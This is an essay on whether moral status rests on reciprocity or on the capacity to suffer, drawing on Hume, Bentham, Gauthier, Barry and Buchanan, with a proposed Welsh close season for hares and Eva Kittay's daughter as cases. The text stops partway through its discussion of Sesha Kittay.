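# Reciprocity and suffering as grounds of moral status, and what is owed to those who contribute nothing

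## Two answers to the question of who counts morally

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it and not merely damage something useful. Hardly anyone now denies this status to adult humans, but philosophers disagree about what gives it to them, and so about who else has it. One answer is that moral claims arise among those who can benefit, restrain or make agreements with one another. Another is that any being able to suffer has a claim, even if it can give nothing back. The two answers differ, for example, over what people owe a wild hare, if anything. A hare does nothing for anyone, though a few people enjoy seeing or eating one, and it is a nuisance in a field of young crops.

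Welsh ministers took up a version of this question in 2026. Wales has no close season for hares, a period when killing them is illegal, so people may shoot them even while they are nursing young. In September, Llyr Gruffydd (2026), the minister for rural resilience, announced a consultation on a Wild Animal Welfare Bill. The bill would make it an offence to kill, injure or take a hare between 1 February and 30 September, with licences for exceptions such as serious damage to crops. According to Nation.Cymru's *Consultation opens on new protections for seals and hares in Wales*, the government is acting out of concern for animal welfare, not hare numbers. The UK government's *Animal Welfare Strategy for England* lists a similar close season among its priorities for the current parliament. *Animal Welfare Strategy for England published* (2025), from the environment department, Defra, explains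 that fewer leverets, or young hares, would lose their mothers and then starve or be killed by predators. By November 2026, Defra had no plans even for a call for evidence, as ShootingUK's *Hare close season* (2026) reported.

The stated reason matters more here than the politics. A close season meant to keep leverets from starving is, on the face of it, for the sake of the leverets, whereas one meant to keep up hare numbers might be for the sake of people who shoot hares or like having them in the countryside.

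### Owing something to a hare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status when there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. Most non-utilitarian philosophers add that people owe it to the being not to ignore those reasons without justification, and wrong it if they do. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, need not speak of owing the being anything. For them, a hare has moral status if its pleasures and pains count toward that total.

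Not every kindness is owed. Someone who puts out turnips for the hares in a hard winter is being kind, but a neighbour who puts out none has not obviously wronged any hare, just as a person who gives to one charity has not wronged the people whom another charity serves. A person who withholds what she owes someone does wrong them. A hare cannot complain, so the question is whether someone else would have grounds to complain on its behalf.

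Some duties concerning a being are owed to someone else, and philosophers call these indirect duties. A man who shoots his neighbour's tame hare has failed in a duty to the neighbour, whether or not he has also wronged the hare. In *Moral Status* (2022), a duty concerning an animal is direct if the person who violates the animal's interests wrongs the animal herself, and not only her owner or the people who are fond of her.

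Immanuel Kant thought that all duties regarding animals were indirect. He gave the example of a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. Kant argued that the man fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge. But the man damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show other people, since those who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with humans. Critics reply that Kant misidentifies what makes cruelty to animals wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* gives the example of someone who sets a cat on fire. If burning cats made people gentler with one another, Kant's reason against it would disappear, but most people would still think that something had gone badly wrong for the cat.

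A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for acting on them. A moral patient is a being to whom others have duties, whether or not it has duties itself. A healthy adult is both, and a newborn baby is only a patient. The baby has moral claims that she cannot recognise, so even if only humans can recognise such claims, it takes a further argument to show that only humans can have them. Theories of morality as an agreement are the most serious attempts to supply that argument, and they rely on some notion of reciprocity.

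### What people mean by reciprocity

The word "reciprocity" conflates at least three ideas. One is contribution, a benefit that one being gives another, whether or not it means to. Another is fair return, the principle that those who receive benefits owe something proportionate to those who gave them. The third is the ability to make and keep agreements. Among adults who work and trade with each other, these often occur together, but they don't have to.

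An earthworm that loosens a gardener's soil contributes something to the gardener, but it cannot agree to anything. Its contribution alone does not settle whether the gardener owes it anything.

For fair return, take a man who pulls a stranger out of a river, strikes his head on the bank and never wakes. He has nothing more to give and he can make no promises. The stranger still owes him something, perhaps money towards his care, and owes it without ever having agreed to. (The independence is only partial. A claim to a fair return can outlast the contribution behind it, but there must have been one.)

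A shepherd in Patagonia keeps every promise she makes. She has never done anything for a bus driver in Leeds and never will, so he owes her nothing in return. But she is the sort of being he could make an agreement with, and some philosophers base moral status on that.

"Animals cannot reciprocate" may mean that they are of no use, which is often false; that nobody is in their debt, which is debatable; or that they cannot keep a bargain, which is true of nearly all of them. A paper on distributive justice, *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity*, shows why it matters which of these ideas a theory uses. It bases the duty to share fairly on a reasonable assurance that *those able to reciprocate* will do their part, rather than on repayment for benefits already received. This condition counts against someone who could cooperate and refuses, but it is much less clear that it counts against a being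 that never could.

### Three views of what grounds a claim

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those self-interested people would accept because each gains from them. Its main proponents are Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, and David Gauthier, in the twentieth. Contractarians want to give even someone who does not already care about other people a reason to be moral, without appealing to divine will or a perfectionist ideal of human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* takes a short version of that reason from the philosopher Jan Narveson, which is that other people can prey on us and we can all do better by cooperating with them.

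A toy example shows the mechanism. Two farmers each harvest 4 sacks of grain when they have to spend their nights guarding against each other, and 7 sacks when each can rely on the other to stay off his land. The outcome of 4 and 4 is the disagreement point, meaning what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement. A rule against stealing is worth 3 sacks to each farmer, so each has a reason to accept it. (Each also has a reason to cheat once the other stops guarding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and contractarians have spent a lot of effort on showing that a rational person would keep the rule anyway.)

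If one farmer is stronger, he might get 6 sacks without a deal while the other gets 2. A deal still brings in 14 sacks in total, 6 more than no deal. If they split that gain evenly, the strong farmer gets 9 and the weak one 5. The difference comes from leverage, the power to withhold something another party needs or to harm it. A party that could neither add to the harvest nor threaten it would bring no gain to split, so the farmers would have no self-interested reason to include it. The hare does harm the farmers when it eats the crop, but it cannot offer to stop, so they have nothing to gain from a deal with it.

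Some contractarians have tried another way to include beings outside the agreement. In Andrew Cohen's proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the parties can agree to owe duties to outsiders. Suppose Bob will sign only if Jane accepts duties to his dog Rosko. Once she does, if she hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Julia Tanner objects that a being's status then depends on who happens to be fond of it, and how fond. Pets would be well protected, but hares would be protected only if one of the parties cared enough about them to make it a condition of signing.

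Contractualism, despite its name, is a very different idea. It holds that moral rules are those one can justify to each person, whatever that person's bargaining power. Its main proponents are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon's formula, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is roughly that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply it, one compares objections person by person. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. Threats carry no weight in this comparison. The strong farmer's power to seize 6 sacks does not justify a split of 9 and 5, because the weak farmer can reasonably reject a rule that rewards people for being dangerous.

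Contractualists ground moral status in persons' capacity to assess reasons, which they say has a distinctive value. Respecting this capacity means treating people on terms they could not reasonably reject, and people who live that way stand in a relation that Scanlon calls mutual recognition. A person need not be useful to have this status, but she does seem to need to be a reasoner in some sense, which makes the hare a difficult case. Scanlon accepts that morality includes more than what people owe to each other, so cruelty to a hare could still be bad in some other way. Contractualists and their critics disagree about whether the theory can go further and support duties for the animal's own sake.

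Sentientism is the view that the capacity for good or bad experience, especially suffering, is enough for moral status. A stone has no stake in whether someone kicks it, but a hare in a snare has an obvious stake in getting out, even though it cannot reason about that stake or offer anything for its release. The best-known modern version of the argument is Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, which gives similar interests equal weight regardless of species. The argument also appeals to philosophers who, unlike Singer, are not utilitarians. Christine Korsgaard, who works in Kant's tradition, holds that someone who pities a suffering animal is perceiving a reason to change its condition, and that an animal can place a person under an obligation just as another person can.

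Sentientists also have rivals who don't appeal to reciprocity but draw the line somewhere other than sentience. Attfield and Humphreys (2025) describe two in *Nonhuman Animals and the Scope of Justice*. Tom Regan grounded rights in being the "subject of a life", which requires memory, beliefs and a sense of the future as well as feeling. Biocentrists draw the line more widely and consider the good of every living thing, including plants.

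Contractarians and sentientists are partly answering different questions, which is one reason the argument between them tends to stall. A contractarian starts with a person who asks "why should I?" and appeals to something she already wants. This answer fails when the other party has nothing to give her. A sentientist starts with the victim and can explain why a hare's pain is bad for the hare, but has less to say to a person who accepts this and remains unmoved. Contractualists try to avoid both problems by starting with people who already want to justify themselves to others, but they still have to explain who counts as "others".

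### Bentham's footnote

The classic statement of sentientism is a footnote in the seventeenth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer and founder of utilitarianism, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. Bentham asks there why the law gives so little weight to the interests of animals. His first answer is that existing laws arose from mutual fear, and animals, unlike humans, have lacked the means of using fear to their advantage. In the vocabulary above, they have no leverage. A contractarian could accept this explanation of how the law came to be as it is, but Bentham finds no reason why the law should stay that way.

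Bentham then compares the treatment of animals with slavery. In many places, he writes, the law has treated enslaved people exactly as English law still treated animals, leaving them no redress if an owner tormented them. He says the French had already seen that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor. He cites Louis XIV's *Code Noir*, which is a generous reading, since the code regulated slavery in the French colonies and did not end it. He adds that people may one day see that a creature's number of legs, hairy skin or tail is no better a reason to abandon it to the same fate.

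Bentham is comparing the excuses rather than the victims, and each excuse rests on a bodily difference that has no bearing on whether the treatment hurts. He then considers two more serious grounds for exclusion, reason and speech, and replies that a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. He adds that it would not matter if this were false, because the question "is not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

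The comparison between animals and enslaved people works well against anyone who excludes animals because of their shape. It is weaker against a contractarian, who can condemn the exclusion of enslaved people because they could reason, make agreements and cooperate, so everyone could have dealt with them to mutual advantage. The same argument can't be made for the hare. But the history of slavery also creates a problem for the contractarian, since enslaved people contributed enormously and got no fair return because they lacked the power to insist on one. If the wrong done to them lay in their suffering, and not only in the loss of a possible partnership, then Bentham's question of whether a being can suffer is the right one to ask about them too.

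The footnote is also less demanding than its reputation suggests. Bentham saw nothing wrong with eating animals, because he thought that they do not dread the future as people do and that death at human hands is usually quicker and less painful than death in nature. He objected to tormenting them. He would probably have accepted a clean shot at a hare in November, but not one in April that leaves her young to starve. The Welsh proposal makes much the same distinction, since it would still allow people to kill hares for four months of the year.

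### Refraining and protecting

Disputes about hares, among others, often confuse the question of whether a being counts morally with the question of whether people must protect it or only refrain from harming it. Someone can be sure that a hare counts and still think that her only duty is to leave it alone.

How much a being counts is a separate question from whether it counts, and a being that counts can still receive very little protection. Attfield and Humphreys warn that if people accept obligations to animals but reserve justice for humans, and justice takes priority, the animals will lose whenever the two conflict. The crop-damage licence in the Welsh bill is a small example of weighing, in which the hare's interest counts but is outweighed once the damage reaches a certain amount.

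According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a very strong presumption against interfering with beings of the highest moral status (killing them, experimenting on them, directly causing them to suffer), which only a narrow set of circumstances can override. Some philosophers add a weaker reason to aid these beings, with many more legitimate exceptions. Most people's judgements fit this pattern, since they think it far worse to drown a stranger than to fail to send the money that would have saved one.

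In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka draw the distinction for animals. They hold that every sentient animal has the same basic rights against killing, torture and confinement, but that duties to provide for an animal, such as by giving it medical care, depend on its relationship with humans. A sheepdog therefore has claims that a hare lacks. Both hare proposals involve only duties to refrain from harm, because they would restrict shooting by people. Defra mentions predators because a shot mother cannot protect her young from them, but no one proposes to keep the foxes away.

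None of the three views by itself settles whether we owe others help or only non-interference. For contractarians, the answer depends on why people make agreements. If they do so mainly out of fear of each other, the rules will mostly forbid interference, which is close to libertarianism. If they do so mainly for the gains of cooperation, the rules can include a good deal of mutual support. Contractualists hold that people owe it to others to promote their interests, within limits that nobody could reasonably reject. Sentientists disagree among themselves. For a utilitarian, suffering is equally bad whether a person or a hard winter caused it, which is a reason to step in. A sentientist who thinks in terms of rights may require only non-interference.

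A partner helps set the terms of its protection because the other party needs its cooperation or must seek its consent. A beneficiary is a party whose good another promotes but who has no leverage over those terms. Under the Welsh bill, a young hare would be a beneficiary, with nothing it could withhold to influence ministers if they changed their minds.

The table compares the three views. It includes fair return because that principle can ground a claim without any agreement or appeal to suffering.

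| View | What grounds a claim | Reason its defenders give |
|---|---|---|
| Contractarianism | A place in an agreement from which every party gains, which normally takes something to offer or to threaten | Even a self-interested person has reason to keep rules that leave her better off |
| Contractualism | The capacity to assess reasons, and so to accept or reject principles | Respect for persons requires terms that one can justify to each of them, strong or weak |
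| Sentientism | The capacity for good or bad experience, suffering above all | Pain is bad for whoever feels it, whatever else that being can do |
| Fair return (a principle, not a full theory) | A benefit already given | Someone who takes a benefit and gives nothing back treats the giver unfairly |

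## Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, thought that people invented justice because they found it useful. He defended this in the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) by changing the circumstances of human life one at a time and asking whether anyone would still need the rules. (By justice he means mainly the rules of property, which is a good deal narrower than fairness in general.)

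Hume writes that if nature gave everyone as much as they could want, nobody would bother to divide things up, just as nobody claims to own the air. If everyone cared as much about a neighbour as about himself, nobody would need a boundary between their fields. He also considers desperate situations. Survivors of a shipwreck take whatever will keep them alive without asking whose it was, and a good man who falls among ruffians arms himself with the nearest sword, whoever owns it. Hume thinks the rules of property are no longer useful in any of these situations, and so no longer bind anyone.

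He then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist and could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment, however badly provoked. Hume concludes that the "laws of humanity" would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could own nothing and would have to give up whatever humans wanted, and only human kindness would limit what was taken. He would not call this a society, because that "supposes a degree of equality".

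His reason is that the strong would suffer no inconvenience from using their power. A man who steals from his equals can expect them to hit back, and he weakens a rule that protects his own goods. A man who steals from one of these creatures risks neither, so a rule against it would do nothing for the people who had to keep it. (The reasoning does not depend on the stronger party being human, and would apply equally to people living among AI systems that had no use for them.)

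Hume passes over a difference between this case and the earlier ones. In a land of plenty nobody is worse off without rules of property, and in a famine the usual rules would hurt nearly everyone. But a rule against robbing the powerless creatures would be extremely useful to them, even though it would be useless to the humans. Since Hume derives justice from public utility, he needs a reason to leave the creatures out of the public, and the only one he gives is that they are too weak to belong to a society. Someone who counts every being's good as part of public utility, as Bentham did, could start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion.

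### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume says that humans plainly stand in this position towards animals, and he leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the creatures in his example are rational and still have no claim in justice. Kant excluded the old dog because it cannot judge, but on Hume's account even a dog that could judge would have no such claim unless it could also resist or retaliate.

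Some animals can make trouble. A bull may well resent a farmer and can hurt him. But like the hare in the crops, it cannot offer to stop, so the farmer will build a stronger fence.

Hume turns next to colonised peoples. The great superiority of Europeans over what he calls "barbarous Indians", he writes, tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same position towards them, and to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were wrong, but the error he points to is that they overestimated their superiority. If the gap had been as wide as they supposed, his argument would have released them from justice. His remark about humanity is a more serious problem for his argument, because kindness was supposed to protect those whom justice does not reach, and by his own account it failed as soon as the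 colonisers believed that justice no longer applied.

Hume adds that in many nations men have reduced women to a similar slavery and made them incapable of owning property. Men are strong enough to maintain this as long as they act together, he says, but in most places women break up the alliance by charm and persuasion, and so come to share in the rights of society. The same logic applies here as before, since the women in his account get their rights by finding some leverage. He does not say that they were entitled to those rights all along because of the work they did, or because slavery was bad for them. Yet he calls the men's rule a "severe tyranny", which is odd if the men were under no restraint of justice.

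Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that the whole passage is really about women. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not make equality of power a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on the extra duties of chastity and modesty that convention imposed on women. Baier thinks this chapter led him to wonder whether women could be parties to such conventions. She also objects that he seems to assume that rules will not cover the weak if the weak have no part in making them. Children have no part in making the law, yet adults can agree to give them rights. On what she calls the most charitable reading, Hume means only that the weak cannot depend on the strong to include them. This claim is much easier to accept, but it concerns what the powerless can expect and leaves open what people owe them.

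### The ancient version

Epicurus held a similar view in Athens around 300 BC. In his *Principal Doctrines* he describes justice as an agreement neither to harm nor to be harmed. He says nothing is just or unjust for animals that cannot make such agreements, or for peoples who could not or would not make them.

This is a test of whether a being can make a covenant, and Hume's creatures, who are rational, might well pass it. They fail Hume's test because nobody has any reason to make a covenant with them. Hume is closer here to Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, who says that people agree to be just because they cannot get away with injustice, and that a man who could get away with it would be mad to agree. According to *Someone Else's Shoes* in the London Review of Books, the political philosopher Brian Barry calls the argument from mutual advantage Glaucon's argument and finds it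 in both Hume and Rawls.

Much of the Epicurean case against animals survives because Porphyry, a philosopher of the third century AD, set it out in *On Abstinence from Killing Animals* to refute it. He reports that Hermarchus, who succeeded Epicurus as head of his school, thought it would be good to extend justice to animals if people could make a treaty with them under which neither side killed the other. But Hermarchus held that animals cannot share in law because they have no reason. Porphyry replies that animals do have some reason. He also argues that people can do animals an injustice because animals, unlike plants, can feel pain and fear. Bentham made a similar argument in his footnote some 1,500 years later. But Porphyry kept a trace of reciprocity too, since he thought that justice meant not harming whatever does no harm, which would protect sheep better than wolves.

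### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier turned the idea into a detailed theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In response to the prisoner's dilemma, he argues that a self-interested person will do better if she becomes someone who keeps agreements with others who keep theirs, because they will then be willing to deal with her. He then has to work out which agreement such people would make.

Each party starts from her disagreement point, which is what she could get by her own powers alone. If the parties can produce more together than these amounts add up to, the difference is the cooperative surplus, and they bargain only over that. Each then makes a claim, which is the most she could receive while leaving every other party no worse off than at the start. Gauthier limits each claim to the part of the surplus that the claimant helps to produce. If someone claimed a share of what the others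 could make without her, they would leave her out.

Nobody can have her whole claim, so everyone has to concede something. Gauthier measures each concession as a proportion:

relative concession = (claim − outcome) ÷ (claim − starting point)

His rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome that makes the largest of these proportions as small as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bargainer compares how much she is giving up with how much the others are, and will settle if her concession seems reasonable.

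Suppose two farmers produce a surplus of 10 sacks, and either could use all of it. Each claims 10 and concedes half, so they get 5 each. Now suppose one of them has room to store only 6 sacks and cannot sell any. She claims 6 and the other farmer claims 10. Under Gauthier's rule they receive 3.75 and 6.25, because each then gives up 37.5% of their claim, and any other division would make one of them give up a larger share.

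In 2013 Gauthier dropped the idea that morality is the solution to a bargaining problem. The parties in his revised theory consider only outcomes in which no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off, and they choose the one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is her actual gain from cooperation divided by the most she could have gained. This equals one minus her relative concession, so his old and new rules pick the same division if the claims and starting points are the same. Both rules divide the gains among people who are already parties to the agreement, without explaining who counts as a party.

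Whether someone is included depends on whether the others gain by including them. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has made this exclusion central to her critique of social contract theories. These groups are excluded because Gauthier's bargainers have no reason to want an agreement with them. Their inability to consent cannot be the reason, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, because the agreement is purely hypothetical. Nobody signs it, and if it were enough to imagine a party signing, one could imagine a hare doing so.

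### Adding something and being able to withhold it

A hypothetical example shows the difference between contribution and leverage. A and B farm together and produce 10 sacks more than they would separately, a surplus that requires both of them. C and D live next door. C adds nothing. D's house, which he can't move, shelters the field from the north wind, which is worth another 4 sacks to A and B.

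The surplus is now 14. A and B have no reason to share it with C, who adds nothing, or with D, whose 4 sacks arrive whatever A and B do. A and B take 7 each, and C and D get nothing.

Now suppose D adds exactly what he added before, but the shelter comes from a screen that he can take down without losing anything. A and B can make only 10 sacks without him, so D can claim up to 4. A and B each claim all 14, since there would be no surplus if either of them left. The claims add up to 32 sacks, but there are only 14, so under Gauthier's rule each party gets 43.75% of its claim, which is 6.125 sacks each for A and B and 1.75 for D.

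The same arithmetic can also reward someone who produces nothing. If D is back in his immovable house and C, who still produces nothing, has a box of matches, she can burn 4 of the 14 sacks. A and B can then count on only 10 sacks unless she refrains. If a threat counts as a bargaining position, C gets 1.75 sacks, which is more than a neighbour who made the harvest larger would get.

Contributing might also harm D. Suppose the 4 sacks come from his labour, A and B are strong enough to make him work, and the work leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 1 sack. (A laying hen is in a similar position, since she supplies eggs and cannot refuse to.) A and B still take 7 each, and D is worse off than if he had never met them.

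This shows that leverage, rather than contribution, determines who gets a share. But the example covers only what self-interested people would agree to, so a contractarian needs a further argument to establish what D is owed and whether A and B are right to give D nothing.

When there are more than two parties, it also matters who joins up with whom. Koons (1994) suggests that coalitions among sub-groups raise a new problem for Gauthier's claim that it is rational to be just. Hume's remarks on women describe such a coalition, in which men maintain a domination that Hume thinks they would lose if they stopped acting together. So a party may be weak because of an agreement among other people, whereas Hume's imaginary creatures are weak by nature.

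### Gauthier's bar on worsening others

Gauthier saw that a bargain could be no fairer than its starting point, and he did not want people to profit from earlier threats or theft. He therefore added what he calls the proviso, adapted from John Locke's theory of property. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes its central version, which forbids anyone to better her own situation through an interaction that worsens someone else's. She may worsen another's situation only to avoid worsening her own. I worsen your situation if I leave you worse off than you would have been in my absence. Merely failing to improve your situation does not count as worsening it.

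C's matches now give her no bargaining power. If she were absent, A and B would have all 14 sacks, so burning 4 would make them worse off, and she may not bargain with that threat. In this respect Gauthier's theory is better than a simple division by threats, and defenders of contractarianism are right to insist on it. But C again gets nothing, and the proviso protects her only by stopping A and B from taking whatever she already has.

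It doesn't help D if his contribution is the house. A and B are 4 sacks better off because of him, but he is no worse off because of them, so they have broken no rule. If they force him to work, they have to compensate him. Lehning notes that Gauthier requires full compensation, enough to leave a person with no net loss, but distinguishes this from a right to the fruits of one's labour or to their market price. A and B must therefore give D the 1 sack he lost by working, and they keep the other 3.

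The table gives each party's gain or loss compared with having no dealings with the others.

| Situation | A and B, each | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's house shelters the field and he cannot move it | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D shelters the field with a screen that he can take down | 6.125 | 0 | 1.75 |
| C can burn 4 sacks and D cannot move his house | 6.125 | 1.75 | 0 |
| The same, with C's threat ruled out by the proviso | 7 | 0 | 0 |
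| A and B force D to work, at a cost to him of 1 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, with compensation under the proviso | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The proviso can therefore raise D from a loss to zero, but it cannot give him any part of the gain. It can do even that only if it covers him. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier says that each party must have acquired what she brings to the bargain without taking advantage of any other person, and then corrects himself to "any other co-operator". The correction fits his reason for having a proviso. People will not willingly keep an agreement that started from coercion, so anyone who needs their willing cooperation has a reason not to coerce them. But A and B do not need D's willing cooperation, which is what it means to say that he can't withhold it.

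If Gauthier's proviso covered everyone, it would protect wild animals surprisingly well. A hare gets on well without humans, so a person who shoots it for sport or food betters himself by making it worse off, which the proviso forbids. A farmer protecting his crop might be excused because he would be avoiding a loss. The result would somewhat resemble the Welsh close season, with its licences for crop damage, but would last all year. Gauthier does not draw this conclusion because he excludes animals from his theory altogether.

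Lehning instead objects that the proviso is itself a moral premise. It gives Gauthier's parties starting rights that they never agreed on, and Lehning thinks they should agree on those rights before they bargain from them. This would make the theory more consistent, but it would not obviously help C, since A and B would have no more reason to include her in the earlier agreement than in the later one.

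### The objections of Barry and Buchanan

Barry's main objection to mutual advantage is that it counts some unjust arrangements as just. As Lister (2010) summarises it in *Justice and Reciprocity*, a much stronger party can dominate a weaker one instead of cooperating, so a rule only has to be better for the weaker party than domination to benefit both sides. If A could take everything B has, an agreement to take nine-tenths of it would leave B better off, but hardly anyone would call that agreement just.

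Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his *Theories of Justice*, applies the objection to animals. He argues that no theory that treats morality as a set of mutually beneficial restraints can give people a direct duty not to make animals suffer. People can train some animals to restrain themselves, and benefit from it, but he thinks it sentimental to regard a trained dog as keeping its side of a moral bargain. He agrees that Hume's account explains a lot of history, including how victors have treated the people they defeated, how European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other species. He thinks this makes it a good theory of when people will behave themselves, but he distinguishes what rational parties would accept for mutual advantage from what could withstand impartial appraisal.

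Rawls builds impartiality into a contract by asking what principles people would choose in an "original position", an imaginary meeting where they do not know who they will turn out to be. Barry considers extending this to representatives of all sentient beings, who would negotiate aboard Noah's Ark without knowing their species. He sees no objection in principle but doubts that it helps much. Anyone who concedes that bear-baiting makes bears suffer already has grounds to condemn it, without asking what she would want if she were a bear.

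Allen Buchanan made a related objection in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). On views like Gauthier's, a person has a claim because of her strategic position, meaning what others stand to gain or lose by dealing with her. On a subject-centred view, she has it because of something about herself, such as her needs. Her strategic position can change without any change in her. D got nothing when he had a house and 1.75 sacks of grain when he had a screen, though he was no needier or more deserving with the screen.

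Buchanan also argued that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have organised the work. C may add nothing because A and B have chosen a way of farming that involves only lifting heavy sacks. If they also kept accounts, she might be the best bookkeeper in the valley. The choice between these arrangements is a matter of justice, and a theory that only divides gains among those who contribute under the existing arrangement cannot assess that choice. The argument is strong for many people who seem unable to contribute. It is weaker for a hare, which would not be a party under any system of farming, so Buchanan's case for animals has to rest on the subject-centred view.

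Reciprocity can have a foundation other than self-interest. Lister describes a position that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed, and attributed to Rawls, in which people are committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well. Someone with this commitment would give D a share of the 14 sacks because he had benefited from D's house, whether or not D could remove it. He would still owe C nothing. Barry replied that this view is still about returning like for like, and so excludes people with nothing to return. D can therefore complain that A and B are exploiting him, which a principle of fair return can recognise, but C's complaint, if she has one, must be that she is hungry and they have plenty.

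A contractarian may fairly answer that Barry and Buchanan have assumed what she is trying to justify, namely that everyone's interests matter. But this answer also limits what her theory can show. If Gauthier is looking only for reasons that would move a self-interested person, and finds none for feeding C, he has shown that self-interest gives no reason to feed C, but not that C has no claim to be fed.

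### How far sympathy protects the powerless

Contractarians can also reply that the powerless have another source of protection. Hume says that kindness restrains how people treat the weak, and he can condemn someone who torments one of his imaginary creatures as inhumane, though not as unjust. The distinction may seem not to matter as long as the tormentor stops.

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, examines how much protection this would give. By humanity, Hume means a disinterested preference for other people's happiness over their misery, which he thinks almost everyone has. It does not depend on getting anything back, and it can extend to the powerless. People can feel it for strangers in distant countries, for the dead and for characters in plays, and Zagorac finds good evidence that Hume extended it to animals.

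The sentiment of humanity, in Zagorac's phrase, "feels extensive, but acts narrow". Hume thought it was wise of nature to make people care more about a small kindness to a friend than about a great benefit to a distant country. Zagorac sees no basis in Hume's theory for calling a person vicious because he does nothing for those outside his own circle. Even within that circle, Hume expected people to do little for others without some benefit to themselves. He did treat some kindness as a duty, such as a father's care for his children and the help that the rich give to the poor. Otherwise, a person who fails to act on his humanity mostly just misses the admiration he would have earned.

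Barry makes the same point about animals. He is responding to the philosopher David Richards, who excluded animals from the original position but assumed that the people in it would know that humans generally sympathise with animals. Barry answers that they would also know how patchy this sympathy is. It varies with time and place, and people feel it mostly for pets and animals that resemble pets, and much less for animals they regard as food, game or pests. Richards also assumed that the people in the original position would see cruelty to animals as a sign of a personality prone to cruelty to people. But Barry says that most of the suffering modern societies inflict on animals is a by-product of the pursuit of profit or scientific publications. Someone who looks after a shed of broiler chickens therefore need not be a sadist or be cruel to people.

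Sympathy can protect creatures better when people write it into law, as the Welsh government proposes to do for hares, because a law also restrains those who feel no sympathy. But even perfectly reliable kindness would not secure what the creatures have, since Hume allows people to take all of it. Gentle usage can only govern how they take it, just as a landlord who evicts a family politely still leaves them with nowhere to live.

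### Bargaining for someone else

The other contractarian reply is Andrew Cohen's, in which Bob bargains on behalf of his dog Rosko. Defenders of animals have some reason to hope it works. Garner (2012) observes in *Much Ado About Nothing* that a contractual case for animals would add to the existing cases based on rights and utility, and would use the kind of theory that has dominated debates about justice.

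Tanner objects that protection would then depend on people's fondness. The person who is fond may also have to provide all the help herself. Suppose A is fond of C and wants her to have 2 sacks. Leaving D aside, A and B split their surplus of 10 equally, and A gives C 2 of her 5 sacks, while B gives up nothing. A could refuse to farm with B unless he contributes half of what C gets, and B would agree if he believed her, since 4 sacks are better than none. But she would have to be ready to lose her own 5 sacks, and B may well suspect that she isn't.

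Worse, B can turn A's affection against her. If he threatens to hurt C, A may accept 3 sacks instead of 5 to prevent it. Gauthier had a similar worry in mind when he assumed that his bargainers take no interest in one another's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that sociality becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to put up with arrangements that would otherwise be against their interests. It also reports Susan Dimock's concern that women are especially at risk, because most cultures train them to put other people first. Gauthier's proviso would rule out B's threat if A's feelings for C counted as part of A's own situation. C would then have the same protection as a neighbour's tame hare, because B would owe it to A not to hurt C.

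A contractarian who lets affection into the bargain also has to decide what else to let in. Rawls and Gauthier both exclude envy and spite because they think these make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. But a man who enjoys shooting hares need not feel any spite towards them. He has an ordinary interest in sport, which would enter the bargain alongside Bob's interest in Rosko. If his desire to shoot hares is stronger than anyone else's desire to stop him, the parties will let him.

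Cohen's proposal therefore works best for an animal whose friend has something the others need and is willing to risk it. It gives less to C, whose only advocate is A. If A moves away, B and whoever takes over A's half of the farm can make a new agreement that leaves C out.

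## A person who can never return a benefit

Sesha Kittay was born with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Her mother, the American philosopher Eva Kittay, wrote about her in *Love's Labor* (1999). Nussbaum's lecture series *Beyond the Social Contract* (2002 and 2003) used that account to test theories of justice. Sesha was then in her late twenties. She loved music and pretty dresses, swayed to songs and hugged her parents. She would never walk, talk or read. Other people had to wash, dress and feed her, and when she was ill she could not tell them where it hurt. Her parents spent long hours looking after her and employed a full-time carer.

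Sesha did give something back, since her affection obviously mattered to her parents. But she could not make an agreement, and nothing she gave would ever come near the cost of her care. Buchanan argued that people who seem unable to contribute often could if others organised the work differently. This argument does not help Sesha, but it is a good answer for Jamie Bérubé, a boy with Down syndrome whom Nussbaum also describes and who she thought would probably hold a job one day.

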